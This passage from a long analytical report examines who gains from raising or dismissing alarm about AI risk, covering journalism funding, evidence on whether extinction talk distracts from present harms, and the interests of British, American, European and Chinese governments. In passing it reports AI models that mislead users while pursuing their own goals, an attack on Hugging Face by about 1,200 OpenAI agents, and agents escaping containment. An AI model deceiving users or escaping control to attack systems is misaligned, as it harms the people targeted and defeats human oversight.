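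Tarbell also pays for individual projects. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* lists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for work on frontier AI companies, AI policy, explanations of AI, its use by governments and militaries, jobs, and China. In October 2026 the centre promised at least $10 million more for newsrooms and other media projects by the end of 2027. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast, and NPR received a separate $250,000, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

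Tarbell depends heavily on one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, shows that it received about $26 million from 2022 to 2026. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave 89% of this, and Jaan Tallinn gave 8%. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. Tarbell also runs Transformer, an AI policy publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*.

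These ties became news after an NBC story in the autumn of 2025 reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell, which was paying the reporter. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, for the news site Semafor, that NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI complained privately. The institute's gift was only about $150,000, or 0.6% of Tarbell's income in the grants database, but NBC should still have told readers about it from the start. OpenAI's complaint was about who had paid the reporter, however, and Tani doesn't report that OpenAI disputed the facts in the story.

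The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed what the 2025 fellows had written and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It argued that many of the stories suited the donors, who have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. It gave no counts, though, and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same subject.

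Most of the Examiner's examples concerned present harms, including deepfakes, cheating, bias, the energy used by data centres and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Only one, about AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, came close to loss of control. Even if the donors were paying for stories about extinction, they might be satisfied with these, since any story about AI's harms could increase support for regulation.

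Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* goes further and calls Tarbell an influence operation that serves Anthropic's wish for protective regulation. It notes that Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic, but that stake doesn't show that anyone told a reporter what to write. Tani found that fellows had criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic and had sometimes written positively about AI.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said the fellows answered to those outlets' editors. Tarbell also says it chooses applicants for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology.

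The rule that editors control the stories protects against crude interference, but a funder can still influence coverage less directly. Tarbell interviews applicants before newsrooms do, trains the successful ones, and pays for more reporting on a subject its donors consider urgent. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, it listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI arriving within 20 years among the problems it wanted to address. That is a legitimate aim for a charity, but not a neutral one.

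Tani thought editors should be careful about accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. The American public broadcaster PBS sets a stricter standard, telling producers to avoid even the appearance that funders have influenced their work. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the New York station WNET returned a foundation's gift for a series less than three months after the first broadcast, to remove any doubt about the reporting. Tarbell's arrangement with NBC would have trouble meeting the PBS standard.

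### Money from AI companies

News organisations take money from AI companies too. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million to a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Half was cash and half was credit for OpenAI's products. The programme helps newsrooms build AI tools, such as searchable archives. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* reports that one local newsroom received $150,000.

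Licensing deals are larger. In May 2024, News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use its articles. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is nearly ten times what Tarbell received from all its donors between 2022 and 2026. Time, The Atlantic and Vox Media also signed deals with OpenAI that year.

Some newsrooms have ties to both sides. Time and The Verge, which Vox Media owned when it signed its OpenAI deal, have hosted Tarbell fellows. The San Francisco Standard and the Seattle Times take part in the Lenfest programme and are also Tarbell partners.

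Tarbell's money is more directly connected to what readers see, because it pays the person who writes the story. Licensing money goes to the publisher, which might then hesitate to offend a valuable customer. Advertising creates a similar risk, but publishers seldom reveal how much any one company spends, so outsiders can't easily compare it with the donors' grants. The New York Times, by contrast, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023, and a publisher in that position might be glad to see AI companies look bad.

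None of these payments proves that coverage changed. Better evidence would come from comparing a newsroom's AI stories before and after the money arrived with those of similar newsrooms that received none.

### Do the media cause the alarm?

Journalists and their donors probably didn't start the alarm about AI, because several company founders and many AI researchers were already worried before ChatGPT and the surge in coverage. Tarbell still had only seven fellows in 2024, so it can't explain the growth in warnings that Ryazanov and colleagues found by May 2023.

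Journalists do amplify alarm about AI. A typical reader in 2023 saw far more articles about AI's dangers than a year earlier, mainly because there were more articles about AI. But warnings can now spread without news organisations. Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience on X within a day, and television interviews then brought it to more people.

Companies that want attention can therefore expect the press to repeat their warnings, especially when a famous executive issues them. They have much less control over what else the press reports. Up to late 2024, most articles about AI's harms covered subjects like jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination, and such coverage does little to promote an AI company.

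## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Up to late 2024, fewer than 3% of news articles about AI mentioned existential risk, so the topic can't have displaced much other news coverage by then. But the distraction claim also covers lawmakers, researchers and donors, who have limited time and money and could neglect present harms even while journalists keep reporting them.

### The case for the claim

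Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its rules for military use. In the Los Angeles Times report of September 2026, she complained that people were again discussing existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today." She thought this suited Silicon Valley because it moved the conversation away from data centres, hacking incidents, surveillance and war.

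Shoker had described the military problem in more detail that February in a blog post, *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. She wrote that leading AI companies have no coherent policy on military use and keep their wording vague to preserve their options. OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021, but in 2024 it replaced the ban with language that gave few specifics. By early 2026 its models were part of a Pentagon drone swarm trial, and readers of the company's policy could reasonably disagree about whether it allowed this.

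Public attention can affect decisions about how AI is used. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in February, and AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that after criticism, Altman promised to change the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The extinction debate does harm if it takes up time that people would otherwise spend on cases like this.

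The episode also shows that military AI can still make headlines. Shoker herself wrote that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had opened a hidden conversation to the public, and that the hard part would be paying attention once the story left the news. By September many of the headlines were about a slowdown. Nobody has measured whether the extinction debate displaced the military one or the story was just no longer new.

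The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about runaway AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its owners. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to a 2024 investigation by +972 magazine. A law that only made AI more obedient would not restrict this kind of use.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further than Shoker. It argues that talk of existential risk and an arms race has let the industry replace established safety standards with vague ones, which speeds up military use. On this account, the talk makes military AI more dangerous as well as less noticed. But this argument relies heavily on the supposed arms race, which many people who fear extinction want to end.

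Another version of this argument appears in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. They object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by countless future generations, because the result will outweigh any present harm. Some people do reason this way, but the worry about extinction doesn't depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would amount to about 80 million expected deaths. Whether it is a mistake to put that risk ahead of present harms depends mostly on whether the 1% is right, which is what the two sides disagree about.

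In 2023, CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton why he hadn't spoken up when Google fired Timnit Gebru, who had raised concerns about harms from AI. He replied that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI taking over. Research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised that year's extinction statement, criticised his answer in the Boston Globe article *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023). But they also thought it was a mistake to treat the two concerns as rivals, because the same corporate incentives lie behind both.

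### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

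Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about AI's present problems, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content rather than tone.

Participants rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed some of these ratings.

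| What people rated | Scale | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (first experiment) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

The headlines reliably made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few results could look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the third experiment. That experiment's figures suggest a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large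 distracting effect is unlikely among Americans. The third experiment included no Britons, which leaves open whether the earlier fall came from British participants.

People in every group of the third experiment also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely.

But Hoes and Gilardi's main test of distraction used separate ratings, which let participants rate every danger highly, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. They did ask some participants to rank the outcomes. They also tested the effect of five headlines, which may differ from that of months of coverage. Their comparison group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story might replace one about biased software.

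In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. This claim is more cautious than the article's title and fits the evidence better.

### Attention and money since 2023

An analysis from late 2023 looked for shifts outside the laboratory. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. It used five indicators:

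- President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. However, three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit concerned dangers related to extinction.
- Google searches for algorithmic bias, and for most of the critics and organisations that work on present harms, rose after the extinction debate took off that spring. A statistical model linked interest in extinction to slightly fewer searches for copyright and AI ethics and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, but found no clear link for most topics.
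- Critics of the extinction debate, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before.
- The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million for two years, after $1 million for three years in 2021. Ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- A comparison with environmentalism, where climate change might have distracted people from air pollution, settled little.

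However, searches for lethal autonomous weapons, the topic closest to Shoker's, fell moderately, by half a standard deviation. The model showed no clear link between this drop and interest in extinction.

Together these indicators make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. They can't rule out a smaller loss, because ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything about AI, and interest in bias might have grown even faster without the extinction debate. The model was meant to account for general interest in AI, but it relied on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search. Search and follower numbers are also poor measures of how lawmakers spend their time, and foundations can take more than a few months to change their priorities.

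Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is evidence that funding is unequal, but not that money was diverted from work on present harms, since the foundation might otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests other reasons researchers study some AI risks more than others, including legal requirements, the industry's influence over universities and a shortage of data on certain harms.

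Newer evidence about governments mostly counts against the distraction claim. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports by AI committees in 18 American states, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of them and misinformation in 44%. Only 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, so optimism about AI is more likely than talk of extinction to have drawn attention from present harms.

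In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed or enacted federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security flaws, unreliable systems and governance failures got more attention than most social, economic and environmental risks. The neglected subjects included environmental damage, which is a present harm, and interactions among many AI agents, which are a newer danger, so this doesn't look like a simple preference for the future over the present.

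National security was among the sectors the documents covered most. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shoker, because a document can discuss military AI at length and still encourage its use. The study also pooled six years of documents, so it can't show whether priorities changed after 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents, and MIT, whose researchers ran the project, warns that the model tended to be too quick to count a risk as covered.

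All of this evidence predates September 2026, when Shoker said the subject had changed. Testing her claim would require counting hearings, bills and research grants on military AI and surveillance before and after that month.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction claim into a formal argument and rejected it. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. In their version, the first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

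1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from real harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues try to show that they aren't.

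They reply that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. The first point is a good answer to anyone who infers from the timing that alarm caused the boom. But they didn't measure how much of the investment came from alarm, so alarm could still account for some of it.

They point out that business leaders have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. The prominence of AI executives therefore needs no special explanation. But this doesn't show whether AI executives would face harder questions about present harms if extinction weren't on the agenda.

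Swoboda and colleagues' weakest reply is to the claim that companies steer the discussion. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company has to respond to a scandal about its own product, whatever it would rather discuss. In September 2026, several companies put future dangers at the centre of their essays and speeches. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, which is plausible but untested.

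In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks, but signed bills on deepfakes. That was good evidence at the time that warnings of extinction were not drawing politicians' attention from present harms. SB 53 has since become law, and Congress has been considering several bills on frontier models, so the legislation would need to be compared again.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that worrying about extinction may lead people to consider other risks too. They rely on the late-2023 analysis for evidence, so their reply shares its weaknesses. They also concede that the two concerns can require different work. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. They show that talk of extinction doesn't have to distract from present harms, but they don't settle the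 factual question of whether it does.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards et al., 2023) argued that people and institutions have finite attention and copy each other's choices about where to direct it. That is surely true, but the extinction debate could take attention from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from AI's present harms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the paper, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg made a similar plea for attention to current problems as a senior executive at Meta, which later opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047. Companies can use the distraction claim to resist rules on frontier models, just as they can use talk of extinction to avoid rules on present harms.

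### Has alarm helped with present harms?

Alarm about catastrophe might even help reduce present harms, if it creates support for measures that deal with both kinds of danger. Biden's executive order, which federal agencies had to follow, is the most promising example. It came five months after the extinction statement and covered many present harms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that minimising existing harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive."

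It is harder to show that alarm produced those parts of the order. The White House had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination and privacy, in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Officials who cared about those subjects would probably have wanted them in any order on AI. Fear of catastrophe may have sped up the order or given it more political weight, but the text can't show that. The order also left much of the military's use of AI to a separate memorandum. After the 2024 election, the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies, as Migineishvili and colleagues note, so any help the order gave was brief.

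California's SB 53 responds more to fear of catastrophe than to present harms. A biased hiring system, for example, would fall far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

Hacking belongs to the debates about both present harms and extinction. Shoker included hacking incidents among the subjects that talk of extinction pushes aside, but they helped to revive that talk in 2026. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argues for aggressive regulation, citing the attack on Hugging Face by about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents. Rules that make companies contain their agents and report escapes would protect today's victims and might also reduce the risk of a later catastrophe. They wouldn't restrain an army whose AI works as intended, so Shoker's military example is the hardest to answer.

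## What do governments gain by raising or dismissing the alarm?

Politicians decide whether any of these dangers lead to binding rules. They don't sell AI models, but budgets, elections and foreign rivals can each give them a reason to raise the alarm or dismiss it.

| Interest | Reason to raise the alarm | Reason to dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and budgets | A new danger justifies new agencies, staff and powers | Without a law, leaders can decide case by case |
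| International standing | Hosting summits and writing rules that others copy | Being home to the leading companies |
| Economic growth | An accident could be very expensive | Data centres bring investment, and share prices rise |
| Donors and employers | Some donors want safeguards | Many investors and technology companies don't want rules |
| Military advantage | A reason to keep chips and models from rivals | A reason to build as fast as possible |
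| Votes | Voters worry about jobs, electricity bills and children | Voters like growth and rising savings |

Officials who agree about the danger can still fight over who should deal with it. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

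### Britain's summit and its institute

In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm."

Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute, saying that companies shouldn't mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. More than 100 trade unions and campaign groups called the summit a missed opportunity because it gave large technology companies too much attention and workers too little. Other critics saw Sunak as a leader who was far behind in the polls and wanted a role for Britain after it left the EU.

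Sunak risked little by giving the speeches, since he said Britain wouldn't "rush to regulate" and no company had to change anything. The institute is better evidence that the government took the danger seriously. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity.

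In February 2025 Britain's new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chairman said it had focused on security from the start.

Critics thought the government wanted to please Donald Trump, who had just returned to office. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety." Britain wanted American investment, and Kyle said the changes would help the economy grow. Labour had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models but hadn't introduced a bill.

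The timing makes the critics' explanation of the new name plausible. But the institute kept testing AI models, including Mythos, for dangerous abilities, while the government ended the institute's work on bias, a present harm.

### An American agency with three names

In London, on the first day of Britain's summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, announced an American AI Safety Institute. President Biden couldn't easily get an AI law through Congress, but he could create an office and ask companies to cooperate with it voluntarily.

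The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute's third name ends in "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers because, he says, the technology is "not artificial". He ordered federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported.

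The small office became more valuable to control after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the office that month. By October the administration planned to have three of the office's senior staff report to those officials. Some critics fear that the White House will suppress unwelcome findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the office more prominence and money, which OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give it.

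### Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." This contradicts his adviser David Sacks, who says the rules would protect those companies from competition. If Trump is right, the executives are requesting rules that could ruin their own companies, which is a reason to take their warning more seriously.

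Trump has strong economic reasons to dismiss the danger. Investment in data centres has sped up growth and lifted the stock market, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Shares slipped on the morning of the "hoax" posts because investors feared that data centres would be built more slowly. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he wrote in a post quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*.

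The government has a more direct stake too. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

A president with these interests would probably dismiss the danger whether or not it was real, so his dismissal is very weak evidence about whether it is. His claim that existing powers are enough is also very weak evidence, because those powers leave the decisions to him.

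### What the administration did about the "hoax"

Trump's officials have treated at least some of the danger as real. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, encouraged some oversight behind the scenes. The Commerce Department has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary process. In June 2026 the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models, and Trump later boasted that it had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

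These actions followed no published standard that would apply equally to every company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration frames model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The White House accord of 29 September calls for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

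Scott Kupor, who co-chairs Trump's AI task force, thinks fixed legislation would quickly go out of date. He and other officials argue that outside audits and reports to boards can replace much of government oversight, because companies that mislead investors break securities law. But securities law protects shareholders, and it offers little to a hospital or city that an escaped AI agent attacks.

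CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the signatory companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to the deferral claim, companies want this kind of oversight, and here the government offered it.

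### David Sacks

Sacks attributes the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the Los Angeles Times report. He told CBS that the alarm was "becoming a panic" and that developers should make their own products safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). His position is milder than Trump's. In a May 2025 podcast quoted by Freedom Bunker, he called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about," but said people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. He has also said he worries most about a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions.

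David Sacks had a financial interest in AI policy while he was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures that he still held in that role, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Before his appointment, he held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, according to SFist (2025).

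Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. Sacks received one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI in June, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that let him profit from his position.

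Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) confirms that he sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts.

His temporary post also limited him to 130 days of work in any 12-month period. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking whether he had exceeded the limit. He left in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time, and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers.

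Sacks's venture firm has invested in Replit, an AI coding startup, and the weapons maker Anduril (Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026)). A company like Replit builds its product on other companies' models, so safety rules that delayed new models or raised their price would hurt it. Sacks's opposition to such rules therefore fits his financial interests, just as Amodei's support for chip export limits fits Anthropic's.

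Sacks could profit from the policies he recommends, though he asks listeners to distrust others for the same reason. This doesn't refute his arguments about capture. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that the conflicts of interest bothered him less than Sacks's judgment. Bannon wants a pause in the pursuit of superintelligence, so Trump's supporters don't all share the president's view.

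### The race with China

Both sides cite China to support their positions. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*). Amodei cites China to argue for chip export controls. After signing the accord, he repeated Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins."

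The argument against regulation assumes that the rules would slow American companies, that Chinese ones wouldn't slow down too, and that the American lead is small enough to lose. Trump weakens this argument when he says the United States is leading "by a lot."

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic said nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, came about six months after Mythos. The comparison covers only one skill, and Anthropic has a reason to describe the race as close because it wants tighter export controls.

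Suppose a safety rule cut the speed of American progress by a fifth while Chinese developers kept their pace. A seven-month American lead would last almost three years. If the rule instead made every American model wait 60 days for release, the lead in released models would shrink to about five months and stay there. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress might slow them down as well. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable.

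The administration's chip policy doesn't fit its rhetoric. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. They included 150,000 for Tencent, now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments. A government that thought losing the race would be a disaster would usually be reluctant to sell its rival the equipment, though supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. On 16 November, however, the department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

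Opponents of testing also tend to overlook that China already checks AI products before release. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The checks deal largely with political content, so they may do little to prevent a catastrophe, but they show that a country can make its companies wait for approval and still compete in AI.

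Chinese officials talk about several kinds of AI risk. Ian Bremmer wrote for GZERO Media that their fears concern foreign espionage and the Communist Party's grip on the country, both of which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had raised in a recent essay. But in January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence without good brakes. A safety framework that Chinese authorities published that September also discusses AI escaping human control.

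These statements are weak evidence of sincerity, however, because a country that is behind loses little by asking the leader to slow down and gains international standing by sounding responsible. Chinese officials also criticise American "fearmongering" while Chinese companies publish powerful open-weight models. Letting foreign inspectors check whether China was limiting its own training runs would be much better evidence. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and its officials have said nothing that proves him wrong.

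Talk of a race can also limit what governments consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes an earlier study which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. According to that study, such promises trap governments, because the money they invest has to bring returns. Oldenburg and Papyshev think that stories of extinction and unlimited progress both narrow the debate. But they analysed only one manifesto from each camp, which can't show that either story changed a government's decision.

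### Brussels enforces and simplifies

The European Commission gained the power to fine AI developers in August 2026, but it was already trying to loosen other parts of the same law. In November 2025 it proposed postponing rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months. It said that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready and that its simplification plans would save businesses billions of euros.

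Enforcing the AI Act gives the Commission authority and lets Europe set rules that the rest of the world must follow. It also costs European industry little, because most of the largest developers are American. Simplifying the act helps European manufacturers and banks, which mostly use AI rather than build frontier models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later.

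The same proposal would give the Commission's AI Office more control over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission would therefore gain some power while temporarily giving up some rules. More than 100 campaign groups attacked the wider package as a historic retreat on digital rights.

Governments in Europe also protect their own companies. In November 2023, the same month they signed the Bletchley declaration, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the large models that many AI products are built on. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both companies hoped to compete with OpenAI.

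The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had quoted the extinction statement in a speech two months earlier. But that alarm did not give rise to the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the law in 2021, when its main concerns were discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products. The part it now wants to postpone deals mostly with those present harms.

### Would they say it if it cost them?

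Few of the politicians' statements would pass this test. Democrats have sounded more worried since the summer, and Barack Obama urged them to put AI regulation at the centre of their policies, according to The Indian Express. Sounding worried was easy while they were in opposition and the public was uneasy. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's safety, not extinction, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), so the votes gave politicians more reason to act on present harms. Democrats will control Congress from January, and they could lose the support of companies and investors if they pass a binding law. Trump, who sees AI as driving the stock market, could still veto it (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their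 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

Some officials have acted against their apparent interests:

- Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records that showed how many chips his own party's administration had approved for China.
- The European Commission let its rules for general-purpose models take effect in August 2025, while Trump was threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.
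- The Trump administration issued its June order against Anthropic, although this hurt an American company in an industry the president wants to grow.

Mast's decision is good evidence that he thinks the chips matter, but it isn't evidence about extinction. Giving way would also have damaged the Commission's authority. The June order is the hardest to interpret. Officials may have feared what the models could do, or the administration may have welcomed a chance to hurt a company it was already fighting. Either way, three months before Trump called the danger a hoax, his government thought the models were powerful enough to keep from foreigners.
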